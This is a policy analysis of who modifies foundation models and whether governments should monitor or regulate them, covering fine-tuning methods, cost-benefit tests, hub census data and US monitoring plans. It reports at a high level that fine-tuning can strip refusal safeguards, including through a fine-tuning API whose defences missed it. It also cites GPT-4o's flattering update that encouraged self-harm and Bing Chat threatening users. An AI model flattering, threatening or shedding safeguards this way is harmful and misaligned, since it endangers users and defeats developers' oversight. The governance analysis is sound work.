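# Monitoring who modifies AI models, and deciding whether to regulate them

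## Who modifies AI models, and why regulators are undecided about them

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Training a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few organisations can afford, but changing an existing one costs far less. Companies, universities and hobbyists do it to teach a general model the vocabulary of medicine, to make it small enough for a laptop, or to undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who changes someone else's foundation model is a modifier, or in much of the policy literature a "downstream developer". The organisation that trained the model is the original developer.

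Rules on advanced AI mostly bind original developers. In the European Union, providers of general-purpose AI models (the legal term for foundation models) have had to document them since August 2025, and the European Commission can now fine providers who do not comply, according to *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026). Regulators have not decided whether such duties should also apply to those who modify models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, advises governments to monitor modifiers before deciding whether to regulate them.

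### Ways of changing a model

A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, and a large model has billions of them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the original developer sets them in pre-training by running billions or trillions of examples through the model for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Most later changes need only a small fraction of that effort.

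Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller dataset that the modifier has chosen for a purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier supplies example inputs with the desired outputs, and the training software adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to them. A hospital might fine-tune a model this way on a large set of radiological images. The examples can also come from a stronger model, which is called distillation. Researchers have used it to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example outputs. The model generates outputs, human raters or an automatic check score them, and the training software makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For a coding model, the check might be whether the program passes its tests.

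Full fine-tuning produces a new copy of every weight, while an adapter is a much smaller file. In the common type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the modifier leaves a matrix of original weights W unchanged, trains two thin matrices B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. Anyone who has the original model can attach the adapter. *Model Merging by Output-Space Projection* (2026) notes that modifiers commonly publish their fine-tuned language models in this form.

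Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. Going from 16 bits to 4, for instance, cuts the file to about a quarter of its size and lets the model run on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging each weight across them. The models have to be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which is why the experiments in *Model Merging* (2026) used models derived from Mistral-7B.

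Scaffolding turns a chat model into an agent without changing its weights. The modifier writes programs around the model that let it search the web, run code, keep notes and work through a long task in steps.

Definitions differ on whether scaffolding counts as modification. Williams and colleagues include it, since their definition covers changes to a model's "externals" as well as its weights. They also list prompting techniques as modifications but exclude people who use a model as it is, so the boundary of their category is unclear. Model hubs, the websites where people publish and download models, use a narrower definition. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four ways a model can relate to its parent: fine-tune, adapter, quantized version and merge. The annotation rules in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise count a model as derived only if it reuses another model's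 weights, not just its architecture or code. Someone who builds a powerful agent around an unaltered model is therefore a modifier in the policy debate but doesn't appear in a hub's records of how models are related.

Derivatives can themselves have derivatives. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced the family of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and found 146 descendants over five generations. Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantizations, and only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives. A model's lineage is the chain of parents it descends from. A modifier at the far end of that chain may never have dealt with IBM, or even with the person who made the version they started from.

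### Open weights and fine-tuning services

How much the original developer can see of these modifications depends on how it released the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and change it on their own machines without telling the developer. With a fine-tuning service, the developer keeps the weights and trains the model on its own computers, using data the customer uploads. The customer then sends requests to the changed model through a programming interface (API). OpenAI has offered such a service for GPT-5.

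A company that runs such a service can check who its customers are, inspect their data, cut them off and withdraw a model. When an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 proved excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI returned to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Control over a service can also fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and the company's defences did not catch it.

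Some modifiers fine-tune someone else's open-weight model on computers rented from a third company. Thinking Machines sells such a service, and its tool for uploading the results to Hugging Face makes new repositories private by default. Outside observers cannot count the models of customers who keep that setting.

### From chip maker to patient

Modifiers sit towards the end of a long supply chain. One example listed in Williams and colleagues' preprint is Meditron, a medical language model. Chip makers and cloud companies such as Nvidia and Amazon Web Services supply computing power, and organisations such as Common Crawl supply data. Meta used resources of this sort to train Llama. Hubs and hosting companies distribute such models, and Meditron's makers adapted Llama for medicine. Original developers usually lack the time and specialist knowledge to do this kind of work. App stores and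 similar platforms can then offer products built on the adapted model to doctors and patients. A single firm may fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and also runs a store for applications based on them.

Some modifiers fine-tune open-weight image generators to produce sexual images of children, and modified image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. In 2025, the British government proposed a specific offence covering AI models optimised for this purpose.

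### What makes modifiers a problem for regulators

Suppose a law requires a model's original developer to train it to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. If a modifier then trains the refusals away, the danger remains even though the developer complied. Williams and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers removed such safeguards cheaply while keeping most of the model's abilities, and one in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened them.

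Modifiers can also make a model more capable. One measure of the gain is the extra training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) that would have produced the same improvement. In a 2023 study that Williams and colleagues rely on, most of the techniques examined matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and many matched more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. These gains, measured in benchmark scores, make it plausible that a modifier could push a model past some threshold of concern on a small budget, but they don't show how often anyone does so.

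A regulator would have to reach many people, but nobody knows how many. Williams and colleagues estimate that there are thousands of modifiers, partly because Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models. Hugging Face now reports more than 2 million. Neither number is a count of modifiers, since one person can upload hundreds of models and some uploads are original work. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which permits modification, grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023, but this is also weak evidence because the figures cover all its customers. Modifiers clearly vary widely. They can include a student with one graphics card, a hospital, a start-up, a multinational and a criminal, so a duty that suits one of them is unlikely to suit the others.

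Modifiers are also short of information. They may know little about how the original developer trained the model, and those who work through an API cannot repair its internal workings. The original developer, in turn, cannot foresee every change. Model cards, which describe a model's training, uses and limits, are supposed to help, but *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that they fall short. It recommends that modifiers test safety again after any fine-tuning, however minor, and mark which parts of the original documentation still hold. This is a modest request for a company, but it could be most of the work for a hobbyist who uploads a new variant every week.

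Regulation is also difficult because people can download models that were trained in other countries. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) considers someone who fine-tunes a model for a local purpose when the model's original training probably broke EU data protection law. It is unclear how a European regulator should treat that person.

EU law already covers some modifiers indirectly. According to the AI Act's recitals, modifying or fine-tuning a general-purpose model can create a new one, and the Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who develops such a model and places it on the market. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this reasoning and finds it still uncertain who bears the duties in complicated cases. The Commission's guidelines offer an indicative test, the one-third rule, under which a modifier becomes a provider when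 the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The EU's AI Office has indicated that it expects very few modifiers to be covered.

### Three options and a recommendation to wait

Williams and colleagues set out three courses for policymakers, which can be combined.

Governments could place duties directly on modifiers, ranging from light ones, such as registering and updating the model's documentation, to heavy ones, such as testing the model and restoring lost safeguards. The main argument in favour is that a regulator could then act against the person who made a model dangerous without going through the original developer. Registration would also give governments some of the information about modifiers that they now lack. But the rules would cover a great many small actors, for whom compliance costs are hardest to bear. Some would leave the market,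 and others would ignore the rules, expecting that nobody would check. Even a willing modifier might be unable to comply if they had weakened a safeguard without noticing.

Governments could instead make original developers guard against modification. A developer might have to test likely modifications before release, vet the customers of its fine-tuning service, monitor the data they use, or limit how much they can change the model. This keeps the law focused on a few well-resourced companies, several of which say they already do some of these things. The approach is much weaker for open-weight models, because nobody can vet a download. The remaining option is to build models that resist tampering, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats as a research goal. It cites an encouraging result in which filtering hazardous biology text out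 of a model's pre-training data made the model over ten times more resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning than methods applied after training did. But Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance makes misuse harder without ruling it out. The approach also has a drawback for closed models, because a company that must answer for its customers' changes has a reason to forbid them outright or to keep long records of what customers do.

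The remaining option is to add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which obliges everyone to take reasonable care not to harm others. Courts would deal only with harm that has already happened, so legislators would not have to predict it, and guidance would let a government try out requirements before making them binding. But an injured person would have to prove that a particular developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, while knowing far less about the model than the developer does. Guidance may never reach thousands of small modifiers, let alone persuade them. The August 2025 journal version of Williams and colleagues' March preprint adds that legislators could write new tort rules specifically for the AI supply chain, and that the EU has withdrawn its proposals for adapting tort law to AI.

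Williams and colleagues draw on all three in their recommendation. They say governments should issue guidance to both groups now, and any law on original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should wait to impose duties on modifiers, and meanwhile track cases of harm involving foundation models and investigate whether a modified version was responsible. If modified models cause enough harm despite the other measures, the case for regulating modifiers becomes stronger. Williams and colleagues expect that some modifiers may eventually need duties, and they outline tests for deciding which ones. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar position on open weights in 2024. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions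 and advised the government to build the capacity to monitor and to act later.

Waiting for evidence of harm before regulating modified models is risky. Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases "surprisingly scarce" and suspect that this is partly because it is so hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. Journalists who report misuse seldom say which model was involved or whether anyone had modified it, so a regulator who only collected press reports could mistake a failure to trace harm for an absence of harm. Nobody can recall open weights, so a modified model that turns out to be dangerous also stays in circulation while officials gather evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general form of this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may be useless or harmful and late ones may leave people exposed. Monitoring therefore has to cover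 more than reported harm. Williams and colleagues call for further research, including a map of who modifies models, estimates of how likely different kinds of modification are to raise risk, and an analysis of what rules would cost.

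## What a regulator would have to show before extending the rules

Monitoring can help a government decide whether to regulate modifiers only if the government knows which findings would change its mind. Williams and colleagues suggest that modifiers should have duties only if two conditions hold. First, the modifier must have raised a risk to an unacceptable level or created a new unacceptable risk, or be sufficiently likely to have done either. Second, placing a duty on the modifier, in addition to the original developer's legal duties, must meaningfully reduce that risk.

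A regulator would have to show both that a modification is dangerous and that the modifier would and could comply with a duty. Otherwise the duty would impose a burden and prevent almost no harm. Williams and colleagues don't define "unacceptable", "sufficiently likely" or "meaningfully", so a government would have to define them before it could say whether the evidence met the test.

### The decision chart

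To show how this might work in practice, Williams and colleagues sketch a chart that sorts modifiers with three questions.

A regulator would have to show that the existing rules already cover the original model. If they don't, the modifier has no duties, because the purpose is to protect those rules, not to bring new models under them. A government could also exempt people who modify a model if its developer has shown that it can't pose an unacceptable risk, even with its safeguards removed. This requirement keeps the scheme small, but it could leave out some of the best-known misuse. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, points out that the open-weight models people use to make sexual images of children have well under 10 billion weights. A law that covered only the largest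 models would not reach the people who adapt these small ones.

If the modifier knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards, the duties apply without further evidence of danger. Original developers usually forbid such changes in their terms of use, but under the chart a regulator could act on them directly.

*Does the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?* This question is meant to catch dangerous changes that leave the safeguards intact. A regulator could list the warning signs: the original developer advised against that kind of change, the new model is much better at tasks that matter in high-risk fields, or the change took a great deal of compute. Williams and colleagues suggest setting the compute threshold very high at first, perhaps at a tenth of the amount that brings an original model under the rules.

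The answers to the last two questions both depend on what the modifier knows, which gives modifiers a reason not to test. A modifier who tests for accidental damage to the safeguards and finds some has reason to believe the model is risky, and so acquires duties that one who never tests may not have. Asking what the modifier ought to have known would weaken that incentive, but it would also leave people who make harmless changes less sure whether the duties apply to them.

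Modifiers covered by the chart would have to register with the authority, stating which model they changed, how they changed it and how they intend to use it. They would also have to show either that the change doesn't raise risk to an unacceptable level or that they have controlled the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or confining the model to a restricted environment. One way to show that the risk is still acceptable is to argue that the original model's safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use) still holds.

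Under this scheme the government has to justify regulating a class of modifiers, and each modifier in that class then has to justify their own change. Aviation law works in a similar way. In the United States and the EU, a company that wants to fit new winglets to a certified aircraft must first test how the change affects the whole plane and obtain a supplemental certificate. In the EU and UK, drug manufacturers need only notify the regulator of minor changes but must get approval for major ones. But aircraft and drug makers are much easier to find than people who fine-tune models at home, and they already hold a licence that the regulator can withdraw.

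### Choosing whom to cover

The chart relies partly on judgement, for example about what counts as a significant change. A legislator might prefer a plain numerical rule, such as covering every modifier with more than a certain number of employees. Williams and colleagues say that a criterion should ideally be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. They list advantages and drawbacks for each candidate criterion but don't score every one against all four requirements. The table gives a full set of scores, some of them inferred where their list has gaps.

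| Criterion | Good proxy for risk? | Easy to measure? | Hard to game? | Not too broad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier | No | Yes | Partly; a firm could use a small subsidiary | No; it covers harmless work by large firms |
| Cost of the change | Weak; misses cheap removal of safeguards | Yes | No; a modifier can stop just below the line | Depends on the line |
| Compute used | Weak, for the same reason | Mostly | No; a modifier can stop early or restructure the training | Depends on the line |
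| Amount of fine-tuning data | Weak; a small dataset can be enough | Yes | No; a modifier can stop just below the line | Depends on the line |
| Type of fine-tuning data | Good for some risks | No; weapons-related data shades into ordinary biology | Partly; a modifier can disguise the data | Depends on where the regulator draws that boundary |
| Gain in capability | Good for some risks | Only by testing the finished model | Partly; a modifier can choose favourable tests | Yes, if the tests track dangerous abilities |
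| Release for open-ended use | Partly; it predicts exposure | Usually | No; modifiers can release the model another way | No; it covers many harmless models |

The measures that a regulator could check most easily are the least informative about danger. Cost, compute and data measure effort, and removing a safeguard takes little effort. Capability gain is closer to what a regulator cares about, but nobody knows it until the modifier has made the change and someone has tested the result. Modifiers therefore can't know in advance whether they will need to comply with a rule based on it. Such a rule would also fail to cover a model that has become no more capable but has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

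Compute is the most familiar legal test. Williams and colleagues call it relatively easy to measure in their list of criteria, but in discussing the chart they warn that modifiers may not know how much they have used. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give reasons to expect trouble even at large companies. It is unclear whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a run that failed and had to start again. Companies have an incentive to count in whatever way keeps them below the threshold.

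Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies according to their size, measured for example by yearly spending on AI research. They want to cover the five to ten American firms that build the most advanced systems, and spending is a reasonable way to identify them. Williams and colleagues, who think size indicates little about risk, are concerned with a different group, those who modify models. Spending is a bad way to identify dangerous modifiers, because they may spend very little.

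Since no single measure is enough, Williams and colleagues combine specific tests with a general one. They think the combination would be relatively difficult to game. The drawback is that modifiers have to judge their own risk, often with little information about the original model.

### Putting numbers on the conditions

A simple cost-benefit test, which is not in Williams and colleagues' paper, shows what a regulator would need to measure. Suppose that a proposed duty would cover N modifiers in a year and that each makes one modification. Let p be the chance that a modification is dangerous. Let H be the average harm that a dangerous one causes, counting only harm that people could not have done as easily with the original model or other available tools. The duty prevents a share e of that harm, costs each modifier c and costs the regulator A a year to run. It is worth imposing if

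**N × p × H × e > (N × c) + A**

The left side is the harm prevented and the right side is the cost of preventing it. Whether modifications pose an unacceptable risk depends on p and H, and whether a duty would meaningfully reduce that risk depends on e. Cost matters because Williams and colleagues also want any duty to be proportionate.

| Quantity | Meaning | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| N | Modifiers in scope | Counts of distinct people and organisations, including those who never publish their models, and the share that meet the criterion |
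| p | Chance that a modification is dangerous | Tests of what each kind of change does to a model, and figures on how common each kind is |
| H | Added harm from a dangerous modification | Incidents traced to modified models, a comparison with other tools, and expert estimates for disasters that have not yet happened |
| e | Share of that harm a duty prevents | Rates of compliance among careless and malicious modifiers, and tests of whether the required measures work |
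| c | Cost to each modifier | Hours and fees spent on compliance, and the value of projects that people abandon because of the rule |
| A | Cost to the regulator | Staffing, testing and enforcement budgets, with comparable registers as a guide |

Some invented figures show how the test works. Suppose 100,000 modifiers are in scope, each makes one modification a year, and one modification in 1,000 is dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous modifications a year. If each causes $1 million of added harm and the duty prevents 30 per cent of that harm, the benefit is $30 million a year. If the duty costs each modifier $200 and the regulator $5 million, the total cost is $25 million, so the duty passes. At $300 per modifier, the total rises to $35 million and the duty fails. It breaks even at $250 per modifier, which might pay for a short form but not for a serious safety test.

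The result also depends on who causes the harm. If four-fifths of the harm comes from people who would ignore any rule, and the regulator can't find them, the duty can prevent at most a fifth of it. The benefit in the example would then be no more than $20 million, and even the $200 duty would not be justified.

H is the hardest quantity to estimate because a very rare disaster can outweigh all other harm. If one dangerous modification in 10,000 led to a catastrophe costing $100 billion, that alone would add $10 million to the average harm, ten times the figure used above, and would justify a far more expensive duty. But with 100 dangerous modifications a year, such a catastrophe would happen only once a century on average, so a regulator couldn't estimate the risk from records of past harm. It would have to rely on experiments and expert judgement, and people who disagree about the resulting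 estimate will disagree about the rule even if they accept every other figure.

### Why most alarms would be false

A regulator could make a demanding duty less burdensome by applying it only to modifications that look dangerous. The regulator or a model hub might screen modified models automatically and follow up on those flagged. Even an accurate screen would produce mostly false alarms if dangerous modifications are rare.

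In the same hypothetical, 100 of 100,000 modifications are dangerous. Suppose the screen catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It would catch 90 dangerous modifications, miss 10, and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of its 1,089 alarms, 90 would be correct, or about 8 per cent.

This happens even with an accurate screen, because harmless modifications far outnumber dangerous ones. If 1,000 of the 100,000 modifications were dangerous, the same screen would give 900 true alarms and 990 false ones, so nearly half of the alarms would be correct. A regulator therefore can't judge a screen only by its accuracy in a laboratory, where researchers may test it on equal numbers of dangerous and harmless models. The regulator also needs to know p, which is how common dangerous modifications are in the world.

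An 8 per cent success rate may still be useful, because the screen has cut the number of models to examine from 100,000 to 1,089 while keeping most of the dangerous ones. If the heavier duty applies only to those 1,089 and still prevents 30 per cent of the harm from the 90 dangerous models that the screen caught, the benefit is $27 million. After subtracting the regulator's $5 million, that leaves about $20,000 for each flagged modifier, compared with $250 when the duty covered everyone. Running the screen at $100 per modification would cost another $10 million and reduce the $20,000 to about $11,000.

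Asking the 999 harmless modifiers flagged by the test to answer a few questions would be tolerable, but removing their models or making each of them write a safety case would be much harder to defend. Running a second test on the flagged models would help. If it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous models and only about 10 of the 999 harmless ones. In practice the two tests would probably share some mistakes, since both might flag a medical model that discusses poisons. Neither test would detect a modification that someone keeps on a private computer.

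### Who has to prove what

Most of the quantities in the inequality are uncertain, so the decision depends partly on what a government does by default. It could leave modifiers alone until someone shows that they add risk, or it could regulate them first and relax the rules if the risk turns out to be small.

The idea of marginal risk supports the more cautious use of regulation. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the danger open-weight models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search, and sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst describes the threat and the people behind it, works out how serious it was without open models, and lists existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, assesses how easily society could defend itself against the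 added risk, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They stress that this doesn't make the six wrong, but that none is enough by itself to show an increase in risk.

They also applied the method to two threats and got opposite answers. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI too. AI models have become far better at finding flaws since that assessment in February 2024, so an analyst would have to redo it. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable added risk. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but a modifier can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and others can then use it without any skill. They thought it infeasible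 to stop the spread of general image models, some of which run on a phone, but feasible and warranted to act against the distribution of models tailored for this abuse. In this case, the marginal risk supports intervening against modified models.

A regulator who applied the method to each modifier separately could conclude that nobody had added any risk. If a hub already offers ninety-nine versions of a model with the safeguards removed, a hundredth adds almost nothing, yet the hundred together may have made such models easy to find. It is fairer to compare a world with this kind of modification to a world without it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method also doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

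*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools. It adds that a comparison made on release day can't show how much harm a model will do, partly because people may fine-tune it afterwards.

Others have made marginal risk a condition for acting at all. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. That year, Rishi Bommasani, who co-led the work on the six steps, and sixteen co-authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also proposed studying the marginal risk of AI for each kind of threat and planning in advance how policy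 should respond to different conditions in society.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that waiting for evidence can make it harder to get. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure, and a good record can be misleading just before a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it. *Pitfalls* compares calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry, and complains that five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors had business interests that the article didn't disclose. In October 2024 the article gained a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Such interests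 are a reason to read an argument closely, but they don't show that it is wrong.

More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules such as registration, risk assessment and incident reporting, because these produce the missing evidence. Without such rules, companies may avoid writing dangers down. They quote legal advice warning firms that an opponent could use internal documents against them in court.

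According to Casper and colleagues, Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, though they didn't say what part regulators should play. Neither group rules out collecting data now. In practice, they disagree about whether governments should compel people to supply it.

The case for binding rules on large developers is fairly strong. Casper and colleagues call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", and they note that leading companies have already promised to do the most burdensome things on their list. But they wrote most of that list for developers of frontier systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan would also apply the rules to a handful of big firms, and they think the main task of regulation for now is perhaps to improve public understanding of the risks. Rules for modifiers are harder to justify. If registering took $50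 worth of each person's time, 100,000 modifiers would spend $5 million a year on it, and the most dangerous ones would probably not register.

Registration could still be worthwhile, because the inequality includes only the harm that a duty prevents, not what a regulator learns. A register might show that only a few hundred organisations make significant changes, which would spare everyone else a heavier duty later. The government would have to compare registration with cheaper ways of learning the same thing, such as surveying a sample of modifiers. Casper and colleagues also consider the objection that reporting rules lead to stricter ones, and answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the information persuasive. That answer is reasonable if policymakers interpret the information correctly, but an official who mistook the 1,089 alarms in the example for 1,089 dangerous models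 would overstate the problem twelvefold.

### The American plan to monitor open weights

The US government came close to adopting a formal system for this kind of decision. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, received 332 public comments and published its report in July 2024. It recommended a three-step monitoring process rather than restrictions.

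The government would first collect evidence about models and what people do with them after release, through audits, its own research and support for outside researchers. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to watch, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. NTIA especially wanted early indicators, since nobody can recall open weights once they are released. One was the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. A short runway would leave officials little time to respond.

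Officials would then compare the indicators with their thresholds. If the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits, they would consider acting. They could restrict access to a model's weights, but NTIA expected that other measures, such as controls on dangerous materials or better filters for fraudulent email, would often work better.

In an appendix, NTIA works through one example, the risk that AI will let more people make a weapon. It proposes two indicators: how much expertise a person needs even with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to the knowledge of an average adult, and how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. Experts would test leading models to assess both indicators, and a grid would match each combination to possible responses. NTIA offered this only to show how a decision might work. It is still more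 definite than Williams and colleagues' advice to act if "sufficient harms" arise, because officials would have to say beforehand what counts as sufficient.

The plan would have needed changes before it could answer questions about modifiers. It tracked models' abilities but included little about how many people modify them, what a duty would cost each of them or whether they would comply. NTIA acknowledged that monitoring would need significant investment and could burden small companies, that compelled disclosures might expose business secrets, and that the government "does not currently have the capacity" to monitor many of these risks and respond effectively. It warned that without better research and monitoring, evidence that justified restrictions might arrive only after someone had built or released a dangerous model.

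Political support for the plan soon disappeared. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's work on AI safety, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). No agency is known to have published the indicators and thresholds that the report recommended, although rescinding the order did not formally reject NTIA's advice. The federal government instead turned to removing rules. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* reports that the Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws.

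Parts of the idea returned in 2026 as models became more capable. In June, Trump signed an order calling for voluntary government tests of advanced models before release. The scheme that officials previewed to companies in early August left out open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as applying to models made by American companies. But *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials at the same meeting said they were considering including open-weight models. On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) said the White House was reportedly preparing to include them.

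The White House finalised the framework that month but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders can't check whether the exemption survived. Test results may also be hard to see. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the government had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, its main testing body for AI models, to stop publishing its findings. Tests of leading closed models could give officials some of the early warning that NTIA wanted, but they would not show how people modify open-weight models after release or how many do so.

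## Counts from public model hubs

People who publish a modified model usually put it on Hugging Face, which keeps a public record of every open model it hosts. Several research groups have copied these records in bulk to work out how many derivatives exist, which models they came from and how often people download them. This is probably the cheapest evidence a regulator can get about modifiers, and it covers millions of models. But it has large gaps, and estimating the number of people from the number of models takes some guesswork.

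### How researchers count derivatives

A census begins with Hugging Face's programming interface, which returns each model's name (including the account that uploaded it), upload date, licence, task, number of downloads and tags. The interface lists only 1,000 models at a time, so Laufer and colleagues requested all 1.86 million in batches. They then requested the text of each model card separately. The collection takes up about 10 gigabytes, or 500 megabytes without the cards, so an official could keep it on a laptop. An early attempt to map models, which they cite, covered 128 in 2023.

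Some of the tags identify a model's parent. A tag that starts with "base_model:finetune:" links a fine-tuned model to the one it came from, and similar tags mark adapters, quantized versions and merges. Connecting each parent to its children produces a family graph. Without merges, each family forms a tree, because no model has more than one parent. A merge joins two branches or two families. Some lines of descent are almost 40 generations long. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 links between a parent and a fine-tuned child, so only about a tenth of the models on the hub were tagged as fine-tunes of another model.

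A count of models gives equal weight to a student's abandoned experiment and a model that runs in thousands of products, so most studies also look at downloads. Raw download figures are misleading because, as *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) explains, they include every request for a model's files, even those from scripts. For example, the developers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, run automatic tests that repeatedly download OPT-125M, an old model that few people use for anything else.

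Shayne Longpre and colleagues, who give that example in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to remove such automatic traffic. Using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025, they counted at most one download per user per day. They also dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models but 97.6 per cent of all downloads. For many comparisons they counted a download only if the model was less than a year old, because automatic traffic dominates after that. Outsiders don't have these logs, so Lambert and Brand have saved the public totals every day since July 2025 to see how downloads change.

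Dropping unpopular models removes more than a million models from the data. This makes sense in a study of the market, but it is a serious loss in a study of who modifies models, because a model can do harm after very few downloads.

The last choice is whom to credit for each download. If someone downloads a quantized copy of Llama, the download could count towards the person who quantized it or towards Meta. Longpre and colleagues treat both as valid and use each for different analyses. A regulator who wants to know which modifiers have the most users should credit the modifier. Crediting the original developer is more useful for estimating how much of the market a rule on original developers would affect, since every derivative inherits something from the original training.

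### Who publishes the versions people download

Before 2022, companies' models accounted for about 70 per cent of downloads and unaffiliated users' models for 17 per cent. By 2025 the companies' share had fallen to 37 per cent and the unaffiliated users' share had risen to 39 per cent, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Shares of downloads don't show how many unaffiliated users there are. "Unaffiliated" also describes the account, so an engineer at a large company who uploads a model from a personal account may be counted as unaffiliated. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that has studied uploads to the hub, notes that organisations choose their own category.

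Much of the shift came from new intermediaries that repackage other people's models. Models from one account, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Two other accounts, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for another 8 per cent. These accounts mostly convert models into formats that run faster or fit on cheaper machines. Other accounts publish adapters that make an image generator draw in a particular style.

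Quantizers complicate any rule that treats all modifiers alike. They count as modifiers because they change a model's weights, and a few of them reach more people than almost anyone else in the field. Yet they usually try to keep the model's behaviour as close to the original as they can, so a regulator who ranked modifiers by downloads would start with the people who change models' behaviour least. But quantizing a model that has no safeguards lets many more people run it, so a regulator might want quantizers' cooperation even if it never requires them to test anything.

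### Looser licences and thinner documentation

Original developers try to control what modifiers do partly through licences. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, which restricts uses such as generating pornography. This works only if each modifier in the chain keeps the terms.

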